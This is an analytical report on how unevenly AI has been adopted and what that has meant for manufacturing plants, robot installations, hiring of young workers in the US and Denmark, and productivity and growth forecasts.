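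"AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. She and her colleagues found signs of disruption at plants that adopted AI, which held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and, in the short run, employed fewer people. At plants at least 25 years old, AI also displaced management routines that had worked well, such as making sure everyone on the floor knew the production targets and having ordinary workers review performance figures. The researchers estimate that losing these routines explains about half of older plants' productivity loss.

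The recovery took years. Firms that used AI by 2017 and survived to 2021 grew faster over those four years in sales, employment and output per worker. Younger plants did best. Their output per worker grew about 2% more for each standard deviation of AI use, which is about the size of the average early loss, although younger plants had lost less. Plants that make a few products in a continuous flow also had smaller losses, as did firms trying to expand into new markets.

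These results may make AI look better than it is because they leave out firms that adopted it and then closed. The data also lack the year in which each firm adopted AI, so they can't be used to work out how long a plant takes to break even. But looking at one plant at a time may miss some of the benefits. Within firms that used AI, plants that hadn't adopted it were about 40% more productive per worker by one estimate, possibly because they could use what the other plants had learned. That estimate relies on the same kind of method as the 44% loss, so it deserves the same caution.

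### Robots

Robots are spreading quickly, but the official totals are a poor measure of AI adoption. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), an industry body, counts any reprogrammable machine that can handle objects and move along at least three axes. A welding arm that repeats one movement therefore counts the same as a robot guided by a new AI model.

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, which brought the number in use to 5 million, according to the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

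| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | Almost 10,500 | +15% |

China accounted for essentially all the growth. The world total for 2024 was about 542,000, so installations outside China were roughly 246,000 in both years. If new AI models were making robots useful for many more jobs, we would expect growth in more places, though weak demand for cars or machinery could be hiding the effect. Within China, the electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries installed 72% of the new robots, according to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The federation credits China's national robotics strategy for the growth and expects labour shortages to keep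 demand rising.

Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026) reports that robot installations in 2025 exceeded the federation's forecast of 575,000. The federation now expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That would be steady growth of about 7% a year after 2026, not the sudden change that some technology executives have described. Jensen Huang has predicted, without giving a date, that all factories will become robotic. Even South Korea, the most automated country, has only about one industrial robot for every nine manufacturing workers, and the world average is one for every 66.

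Elon Musk said Tesla would have humanoid robots for its own use in 2025 and, he hoped, for other companies in 2026. The federation's totals don't show whether Tesla met those dates, because they don't list humanoids separately. A fair test would count the humanoids doing regular production work, excluding staged demonstrations, and record what each one does and how often a person has to step in. The federation's trends for 2026, reported in Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026*, included humanoids proving their reliability and efficiency, which suggests that the industry didn't regard either as established when the year began.

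Simpler mobile robots are selling in large numbers. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, and 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics. Many of these work outside manufacturing, in places such as warehouses.

### Why factories are harder than software

Trying something out uses almost no resources in programming, but in a factory it uses up materials and machine time. McElheran and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that improves a production line by trying new machine settings. Some of those settings will be worse than the current ones, so the plant loses output while the algorithm tests them.

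Data are also scarcer in manufacturing. People have published enormous amounts of text and code, but very few records of how hard to push a connector into its socket. The problem is worst in job shops, which make small batches to order and may never produce enough similar items to train a camera system to recognize faults. Job shops were one of the two groups in which having AI expertise didn't lead to more AI use.

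When mistakes stop a production line, even a small error rate can cut output substantially. Suppose a robot places 600 parts an hour and each mistake stops the line for two minutes. At a 99% success rate, the robot makes six mistakes an hour and the plant loses 12 minutes, or a fifth of its output. At 99.9%, the plant loses just over one minute. Most programmers would be very happy with a 99% success rate, but it would be useless on this line. Some plants may also run a second line as a backup while they learn to trust the AI, which adds to the cost.

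Cost was the obstacle that plant managers named most often in 2021.

| Barrier to using AI | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Cost | 43% |
| No clear use for it | 28% |
| Lack of AI expertise at the plant | 12% |
| Employees' attitudes | 9% |
| Uncertainty about regulations or standards | About 1% |

More recent Census data for all industries suggest that firms doubt AI's usefulness instead. Firms with no plans to adopt AI most often say it is "not applicable" to their business, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Many of them are probably thinking of chatbots, whereas a plant manager considering AI in 2021 had to think about cameras, sensors and engineers.

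The 1% for regulations and standards is a poor guide for companies planning to use humanoids. Most industrial AI in 2021 made predictions or inspected products, and a wrong sales forecast can't injure a worker. A company can fence off a robot that repeats one movement. Showing that a robot is safe is much harder if it chooses its own movements and works beside people, and the company may have to repeat the tests whenever the robot's AI model changes.

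Factories also keep their equipment for a long time. Based on the federation's forecasts, they will install about 2.9 million robots between 2026 and 2029. Even if all of these used a new AI model, older robots would still outnumber them at the end of 2029 unless factories had scrapped more than 2 million of the 5 million now in use.

### What better models could change

Better models could help most with the shortage of data and expertise. A vision model that recognised a scratch after seeing three examples instead of 3,000 would make automatic inspection practical for many job shops. More capable models should also make fewer mistakes, though a plant would still have to run them for months to find out whether they succeed 99% or 99.9% of the time.

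Coding agents could also remove part of the cost. The federation reports that easier programming and system integration are already making robots cheaper to deploy. Suppose an arm costs $50,000, and engineers charge another $100,000 to program it and connect it to the line. If coding agents halved the engineers' bill, the total would fall by a third, from $150,000 to $100,000, with no change in the arm's price or abilities.

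Models can do little about the price of motors, the cost of stopping a line to install equipment, or the working life of machines a company already owns. They could help engineers prepare safety tests, but someone still has to run them and take responsibility for the result. Improvements in AI should therefore reach inspection, maintenance and scheduling sooner than robots, because a plant can often update the software behind an existing camera without replacing the machines around it.

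## What has uneven adoption done to jobs?

Employers in the US and Denmark have been hiring fewer people, especially young people, for office jobs that are highly exposed to AI. But total employment has kept growing, and layoffs don't explain the shortfall. Excluding computing jobs barely changes the US shortfall, even though programmers use AI far more than anyone else. Economists still disagree about how much of the shortfall AI caused.

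### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a paper by three Stanford economists. They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. They followed the firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees.

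The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups. The most exposed group includes accountants, receptionists and software developers, and the least exposed includes cleaners, plumbers and car mechanics. The researchers then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment fell by about 11% among the exposed young workers and grew by about 10% among the others. With the same growth, the exposed group would have had 110 jobs for every 100 it started with. It had 89, which is 19% fewer (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

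The shortfall came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave their employers, which is the opposite of what we would see if firms were replacing them with AI. Base pay hardly changed.

These losses are small compared with the whole workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in a similar ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall among that 57% is therefore about 0.5% of all jobs. Total employment at the firms rose by 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by 4%.

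In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) led with a 16% relative fall by September 2025. They compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so that a company freezing all its hiring wouldn't look like an effect of AI. By the simpler measure, which isn't directly comparable, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

The within-firm result has weakened since the economists improved how they match job titles to exposure scores. When they apply the rules of their first version to the current data, the relative fall is only about 5% in the most exposed fifth and not statistically significant, though it is still about 12% and significant in the next fifth. They acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much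 of the pattern AI caused.

### Software developers and everyone else

Young software developers have done worse than most. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that their employment fell by 20%, while US listings for software jobs rose by 15%, mostly because of senior and AI-related roles. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates its payroll figures monthly, shows that employment fell sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fell modestly among those slightly older, and grew among the rest.

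Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that leaving out every computing occupation only shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points. Leaving out technology companies instead reduces it to 16.6 points. If heavy AI use were causing the gap, we might expect software to account for much of it.

Customer service representatives have followed much the same pattern as developers, although only 30% of them use AI at work, compared with 79% of developers. Employers may be replacing some representatives with chatbots, or something other than AI may be hurting young people in both jobs.

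How people use AI seems to matter more than how much they use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of Claude use to estimate the shares of AI use in each occupation that were automation and augmentation. In occupations where automation was one standard deviation more common, young workers' employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower. The link was weaker for older workers, and augmentation was not linked to losses. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because other causes, such as higher interest rates, wouldn't obviously hurt young people most in the jobs that Claude's users automate. However, the evidence depends on a classifier and on data from one company's customers.

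Comparing states gives similar but weaker support. In the states that use Claude most, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19%, and the fall was smallest in the states that use it least. Heavy-use states probably also have more technology companies, which hired a lot during the pandemic.

The gap also doesn't show what happens at a firm after it adopts AI. Chen and Stratton studied software firms that adopted coding agents and found no significant effect on employment.

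### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several alternative explanations by comparing occupations that were otherwise similar. The table uses a sample of firms going back to 2018 and shows how much more employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference, in percentage points |
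|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1, borderline |
| All three | 8.0, not significant |

US interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and could have discouraged hiring. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly captures goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs.

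Employment in exposed occupations grew unusually fast early in the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. Young workers' relative employment in these jobs rose to about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. Over-hiring can't easily explain the other 17 points unless firms overcorrected.

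A US tax change that took effect in 2022 stopped firms from immediately deducting the cost of research, including software development. The employment gap remains when technology firms or computing jobs are excluded, so the tax change can't explain most of it. But it could still account for some of the job losses among software developers, which these exclusions don't test.

**Outsourcing and remote work.** Companies that let people work from home may find it easier to hire abroad, and young staff may learn less when they rarely see their colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap even in jobs that can't be done remotely, such as bank teller. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link with AI largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat that analysis with payroll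 data, they found the opposite, as the link with AI remained and the link with remote work faded. Nobody has shown which dataset is more reliable on this question.

Education is the most serious challenge, because adjusting for it cuts the gap in half. Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, or demand for graduates may have weakened for other reasons. But AI may also be best at knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to separate in the data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

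Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, blames a slow job market, in which employers neither hire nor fire many people, according to Fortune (2026). New graduates suffer most in such a market because they don't yet have jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. Recent figures partly support Slok's explanation, at least for women. In the past year, employment of young women fell by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, but it also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth. Employment of young men fell by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed.

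### National data and timing

In the payroll records, young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 13 percentage points behind their employment in the least exposed jobs between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large national household survey run by the government, it fell only 2 points behind. That difference is within the survey's margin of error, so the true gap could be zero.

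Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. The two sources nearly match in professional services, information and finance, which have many of the office jobs that AI companies' forecasts are about. The gap in these industries is 23 points in the payroll records and 21 in the survey, so it is probably real, whatever its cause. But it would be a mistake to apply the 19% figure to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

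The timing also suggests that AI caused only part of the gap. With the fullest set of controls, the declines in exposed occupations become statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks the earlier declines probably had other causes. This makes sense because few firms could have replaced a junior employee with a chatbot in early 2023.

Anthropic's March 2026 study found a similar pattern in other US data. It found no mass unemployment but slower hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, according to Rediff's *Anthropic Study* (2026). According to AI Directory, the rate at which young people find such jobs has fallen by about 14% since 2024.

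### Danish firms that adopted early

Studies of exposure compare occupations regardless of whether employers use AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), from Denmark's central bank, looks at firms that do use it by combining an official survey of firms' technology use with a register of every wage payment in the country.

The researchers estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far the firm departed from that trend. They compared these departures between firms that first used AI in 2023 and firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

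| Group, by late 2025 | Employment relative to its expected path |
|---|---|
| All firms that adopted in 2023 | 11% below |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 staff | About 15% below |
| Larger adopters | No clear change |
| Adopters' jobs in AI-exposed occupations | About 25% below |
| Adopters' jobs in other occupations | About 7% below |

A firm whose employment is 11% below its expected path may still have grown. For example, a firm with 50 employees that was on course for 60 would have about 53. The shortfall came from hiring fewer people rather than layoffs, and it was larger among young graduates. Wages didn't respond.

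These results are stronger than the American ones in one respect, because the researchers knew which firms had adopted AI. But firms choose when to adopt. A manager who wants a leaner company might both buy AI and cut hiring for that reason, and Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. Two years is also a short period for projecting a firm's growth, especially just after a pandemic. If the adopters had been growing unusually fast, many would have fallen short of the projection even without AI.

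The effect is also surprisingly strong among firms that started with the chatbots of 2023, about half of which say AI hasn't yet been profitable. Small firms may have found it easy to leave a vacancy unfilled, or they may have cut hiring because they expected savings that didn't arrive.

AI adoption has had no visible effect on total Danish employment, because the adopting firms that fell behind employ too few people to change the total. Industries more exposed to AI did lose jobs, but adoption accounts for only about a quarter of those losses. The rest came from these industries having more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. If American occupations are similar, comparing jobs by exposure would make AI's effect look several times larger than it is.

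The central bank's results are mostly consistent with the earlier Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings in 11 occupations. That study looked at workers and their pay, and the central bank also found that pay didn't change. A firm that leaves a vacancy unfilled doesn't reduce its current employees' earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard also published in 2025, when any effect had had less time to appear. In the central bank's data, the gap grew fairly steadily from 2023 and had reached only about 6% after two years.

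### What employers report

Few American employers say that AI has reduced their workforce. In the Census Bureau's extra questions from late 2025 and early 2026, Bonney and colleagues found that only 2% of firms reported AI-related decreases in employment. The figure isn't weighted by number of employees, so the share of workers at such firms could be higher. Managers may also not report a decrease if they hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, as two-thirds of the companies in Anthropic's interviews said they had.

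Job cuts were more common at firms that used AI in many business functions or had invested in adapting their operations to it. Once the researchers accounted for this, employees' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link with job cuts. This finding is consistent with the American payroll data, where young people's job losses were associated with automation rather than augmentation. It also suggests that the light use typical of most office jobs is unlikely to eliminate many of them.

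Anthropic has reported a much larger change in its own hiring. Junior employees made up 27% of its new technical staff in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, and their share of all its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Job openings for juniors dropped sharply after December 2025.

The number of juniors at Anthropic may nevertheless have risen. A group whose share falls from 21% to 14% still grows if the total increases by more than half. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Anthropic tripled in size over the past year and that its technical workforce also grew. If technical staff had doubled, for example, 21 juniors out of 100 would have become 28 out of 200.

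Some of the shift seems to be due to AI. In an internal survey in April, about a third of managers of machine-learning teams and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of it. Teams that relied heavily on Claude found it could take over routine coding and debugging. But most managers didn't report hiring less. A famous, fast-growing company can also fill its vacancies with experienced people if it prefers them.

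Outside researchers have questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's report, according to a Guardian article cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a report describing its staff as "a thin layer" on top of its agents also advertises the agents. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. That makes its count of six agent hours for every employee hour a poor measure of how much human work the agents replaced.

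Anthropic's experience also can't show what would happen at a company that isn't growing. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a team that wrote short texts for Anthropic's website until AI took over that work, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. An insurer with a steady number of customers would have fewer new jobs to offer.

### Is the forecast for entry-level jobs on course?

In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The one-year version of that forecast failed, since nothing close to half of these jobs had disappeared by May 2026. The five-year version runs until May 2030, and the losses we should expect by now depend on how they build up over that period.

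| Way of losing half the jobs in five years | Loss in the first year |
|---|---|
| The same number of jobs each year | 10% of the original jobs |
| The same percentage of the remaining jobs each year | 13% |
| Losses that double each year | 1.6% |

In the year to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell by 4.3%, according to ADP Research. This group is only a rough proxy for entry-level office workers, and AI probably didn't cause all of the fall. Even the full fall is well below half of what either steady path requires. At 4.3% a year, losing half the jobs would take about 16 years.

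But it is more than enough for the path on which losses double, because more than half of the losses on that path come in the final year. The first year's total therefore can't rule out Amodei's forecast. A better test is whether the losses are speeding up, and so far they don't seem to be. The gap between more and less exposed young workers grew by an average of 5.6 percentage points a year between November 2022 and July 2025, and by about 4.4 points a year from then until June 2026. Use of agents grew enormously in that last year, so an acceleration should have begun then.

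Mass automation should also lead employers to lay people off, as well as leave vacancies unfilled. Job losses should spread to experienced workers, and total employment in exposed occupations should fall. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* shows only faint signs of a gap among workers up to age 34. It also shows that total employment in exposed occupations was 0.1% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, while employment in the least exposed occupations grew by 1.1%. Amodei also warned of unemployment of 10–20%, but the number of Americans on company and government payrolls rose by about 3% between November 2022 and June 2026.

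AI's effect on jobs may show up in Denmark before it does in the US. The share of surveyed Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, so most adopters have had little time to change their hiring. If they follow the firms that adopted in 2023, the hiring shortfall at small companies should start to show up in national employment by about 2028. If it doesn't, the first adopters were probably unusual, or the workers they didn't hire found jobs elsewhere.

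## What does uneven adoption imply for productivity and growth?

AI use in US offices is probably worth a little under 1% of national output so far. About half of that comes from software work, which accounts for only 6% of wages. Growth over the next few years therefore depends more on whether other office workers start to save as much labour as programmers do than on programmers getting faster. Economists forecast anything from almost no effect to nearly two percentage points of extra growth a year, mostly because they disagree about how widely people will use AI and how much labour each user will save.

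### From cost savings to growth

Most of these forecasts rely on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In plain words:

gain in the economy's productivity ≈ share of all costs affected × cost saving

If road haulage makes up 5% of the economy's costs and a new engine makes it 20% cheaper, the economy can produce about 1% more with the same resources (5% × 20%). The drivers and fuel that hauliers no longer need can be used to produce something else.

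The theorem is accurate only for fairly small changes, in markets where prices reflect costs. It also describes a one-time gain. Once every lorry has the new engine, output stays 1% higher, but growth returns to its old rate. For AI to raise growth for ten years, it has to spread every year to more work or save more on the same work.

### Software and other office work

Computing staff are well paid, so they account for a larger share of wages than of jobs. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage survey for May 2023, they held 3.4% of US jobs and earned about $113,000 a year on average, compared with $65,000 for all workers. They therefore received about 5.9% of all wages. Managers, business and finance staff, legal workers and clerical staff together received about 34%. Labour makes up roughly 60% of the economy's costs.

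For savings in software, we can use Chen and Stratton's latest estimate that firms finish 14% more tasks after adopting agents, which means about 12% less labour per task. For other office work, the most useful figure is probably from Suh and Oh's Korean survey, in which AI users reported saving 3.8% of their working time.

| | Software and computing | Other office work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all US wages | 5.9% | 34% |
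| Share of all costs, with labour at 60% | 3.5% | 20% |
| Workers who use AI | 78% | 45% |
| Labour saved by those who use it | 12% | 3.8% |
| Gain in national output | 0.33% | 0.35% |

The gain for all office work, including software, is about 0.7%. Software contributes nearly half of that, although other office jobs account for almost six times as much of the country's wages.

Higher adoption alone wouldn't change this estimate much. The 45% is the rate for all US workers, and office workers probably use AI more. Allen reports rates of 62% in professional services and 63% in finance for November 2025. At 62% adoption, the gain from other office work would be 0.48%, and at 100% it would be only 0.78%. But if the people who already use AI saved 12% of their labour, as in software, the gain would be 1.1% with no new users, which is more than universal adoption would produce at the current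 savings per user.

These figures are rough. The 14% estimate is only borderline significant, and the 78% includes programmers who use AI but don't have agents. The Korean workers estimated their own savings in mid-2025 and may not have turned them into extra output. The calculation ignores what AI costs to run and omits teachers, engineers and designers. The true gain could easily be half or twice as large.

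By the same method, if other office workers reached programmers' adoption rate and savings within three years, the gain from their work would rise from 0.35% to about 1.9%. That would add half a percentage point to annual growth for those three years.

### Why forecasts differ so much

The best-known low forecast comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He got there in three steps:

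1. AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, weighted by wages.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would cut labour costs for these tasks by 27%, or about 14% of their total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

He then reduced this to 0.53%, because early studies mostly covered tasks that are easy to learn. His inputs are now quite old. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the 27% is an average from the early experiments on writing and customer support.

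Anthropic's figure was much higher. It initially estimated that AI could raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for a decade if everyone used late-2025 models for the tasks that Claude's users already did with them. In January 2026, it lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for tasks at which Claude failed.

| Forecast | What it measures | Extra growth a year, in percentage points |
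|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Total factor productivity | 0.07 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Labour productivity | About 1.5 |
| Anthropic, ignoring failures | Labour productivity | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, allowing for failures | Labour productivity | 1.0–1.2 |

Total factor productivity is output for a given amount of labour, equipment and other inputs, while labour productivity is output per hour of work. Labour productivity tends to rise more because firms invest in more equipment. Dividing Acemoglu's figure by labour's 60% share of costs gives labour productivity growth of about 0.11 percentage points a year, still a tenth of Anthropic's lower estimate.

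Most of the remaining difference comes from two assumptions. Anthropic assumed full adoption, while Acemoglu assumed that firms would use AI for 23% of the tasks it could affect, which makes Anthropic's estimate about four times as large. Anthropic also assumed that AI typically cuts the time for a task by about 80%, compared with Acemoglu's 27%, which roughly triples the estimate again. The 80% is based on Claude's estimate of how long its users' tasks would otherwise have taken, and it doesn't count the time people spend checking the result after the conversation ends. Acemoglu's adoption figure looks too low in 2026, but Anthropic's time savings are far above anything researchers have measured for finished work.

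The correction for failures depends on which models people use. The conversations date from November 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, but newer models can handle much longer tasks, so the correction would probably be smaller today.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that US labour productivity growth could rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. He rejected the idea of 10% annual growth, which some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

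The "double-digit GDP growth" that OpenAI predicts would require much more than automating office work. Suppose AI did all the office work in the first table for free, and everyone it replaced found equally productive work elsewhere. The economy would save 24% of its costs and could produce about 32% more, which is less than three years of growth at 10%. Extra investment would raise the total, but sustaining 10% growth would require AI to transform factories, construction and care work, or to speed up invention.

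### Delayed gains

The simple calculation could understate AI's eventual effect because firms have to reorganise before they benefit. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes the classic case, the electrification of factories. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in US factories in 1899, and manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. Manufacturers first had to redesign their factories, as Rinehart (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate.

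Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why official productivity figures can even fall at first. Suppose a law firm has 100 employees, and five of them spend a year organising its files and writing instructions for agents. The firm does 5% less legal work for the same number of paid hours, so its measured productivity drops by 5%. The five employees have built something valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. If the firm then does 10% more work than before, its measured productivity jumps, and part of that jump is the return on the earlier year's work. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

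The dip could be large enough to hide the whole benefit so far. If office workers spent 3% of their time, a little over an hour a week, learning to use AI and reorganising their work, measured output would fall by about 0.7% (3% × 24%).

Furman told Yicai that he sees firms at every stage of the J-curve. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have seen no gains yet, most haven't started using it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have learned how to make large gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed US executives and found that measured gains lag behind perceived gains. This could mean that the benefits are still to come, or that executives are too optimistic. Factories that adopted older kinds of AI took years to recover from an early loss, which supports the J-curve more directly.

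The main problem with the theory is that it can be used to excuse almost any disappointing figure, since a fall in productivity can be read as a sign that firms are investing and a rise as a sign that the investment is paying off. In February, Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported Brynjolfsson's view that the US was moving into the "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025. Researchers could test the theory by checking whether firms that reorganised early are now pulling ahead of similar firms that only bought licences. A rise in national productivity is much weaker evidence, because many other things affect it.

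If Johnston and colleagues are right that offices can adapt faster than factories did, the dip in productivity will be shorter than it was for electricity. But Baily, Byrne and colleagues point out that revolutionary technologies have historically been slow to spread through the economy.

### Bottlenecks

Other forecasts may be too high because they assume that each improvement in AI will save the same percentage of time. Suppose producing something takes 100 hours of work, and AI can help with 30 of them. If AI halves the time for those 30 hours, the total falls to 85 hours, a saving of 15%. If a better model halves it again, the total falls by another 7.5 hours, or 9%, and a third halving saves 5%. A forecaster who kept using the original 30% share would expect 15% each time. Even if AI eliminated those 30 hours, 70 hours of work would remain.

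Across the whole economy, too, the tasks that AI makes cheap become a smaller share of costs, and the tasks it can't do become a larger share. This is one reason rapid progress in software could coincide with ordinary GDP growth.

Firms already face a version of this in software, where code review holds back much of the extra code that agents write. The 14% estimate is for finished tasks, so using it in the first table doesn't count unreviewed code as output. The estimate doesn't account for bottlenecks outside the firm, such as customers who have no use for more software.

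There are two good replies to the bottleneck argument. People can reorganise work to remove a slow step, and AI can learn to help with some of the 70 hours of work that it couldn't do before. If a better model could help with 20 of those hours, AI would save time on a larger share of the work. Lower prices may also increase demand, as in the Jevons paradox. If software became 20% cheaper and customers bought 50% more of it, spending on software would rise by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), so its share of the economy would grow instead of shrinking.

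Bottlenecks are therefore a stronger objection to forecasts in which AI keeps getting better at the same tasks than to those in which it keeps learning new ones. The slow uptake in office work outside software engineering is a reason to take bottlenecks seriously for the next few years, since people there still have to check the output, find missing context and take responsibility for mistakes.

### Cheaper software and faster research

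Concentration in software could be good for growth if programmers' gains spread to everyone else. Hulten's theorem already includes the savings to hospitals and banks from getting their existing software more cheaply. It doesn't include the value of software that was previously too expensive to build, such as a scheduling program for a small clinic. Employees with no programming experience have built tools like this at some of Anthropic's customers, but nobody has measured what the tools are worth.

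Coding agents could also raise productivity in other jobs by speeding up AI research. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. Faster improvement could give people in those jobs cheaper and better AI, as OpenAI argues. Lower prices alone may do little to spread AI to other kinds of work, since price has had little effect on what Anthropic's customers use AI for. Better models would help more, particularly if they left people fewer mistakes to find.

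The largest possible spillover is to research in general. Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and an invention that helps people invent, like the microscope. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, think AI is already speeding up research. Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids.

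Faster research matters because its effect on growth repeats every year. Suppose research adds one percentage point a year to growth, and researchers spend half their time on coding and analysis. If AI makes that half ten times as fast, a project that took 100 hours takes 55, and researchers can finish 1.8 times as many projects. If discoveries increased in proportion, growth would be 0.8 points higher every year, so a single year would add more than the entire 0.7% gained from office work so far.

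Spillovers from research are the most plausible route to very fast growth, but there are strong reasons to expect less. Research has bottlenecks that faster coding doesn't remove, such as the length of clinical trials and the speed at which cells grow. Easier discoveries also tend to come first, and each further advance may take more effort. Even a great mathematical proof may not raise anyone's output for decades. Research spillovers are also the part of the growth forecasts with the least evidence from the economy so far.

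### What the productivity figures show

US productivity is growing at a healthy but not unusual rate. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, puts average growth at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since then.

A single quarter's productivity growth is a poor guide to AI's effect. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), up from 1.4% in the second, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If AI has added 0.7% to productivity since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, that is only about 0.2 percentage points a year, far too little to detect among swings of this size. Manufacturing productivity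 grew at a rate of just 0.3% in the third quarter, which shows no sign of a boost from AI.

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small, and that the recent improvement comes mostly from causes that predate generative AI. Furman puts average growth since the end of 2019 at 2.1% a year and thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total. His estimate is close to the 0.7% in the first table, though both are rough. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. He told Yicai that growth in 2024 and 2025 didn't come from higher total factor productivity, which by his calculations was falling in 2026.

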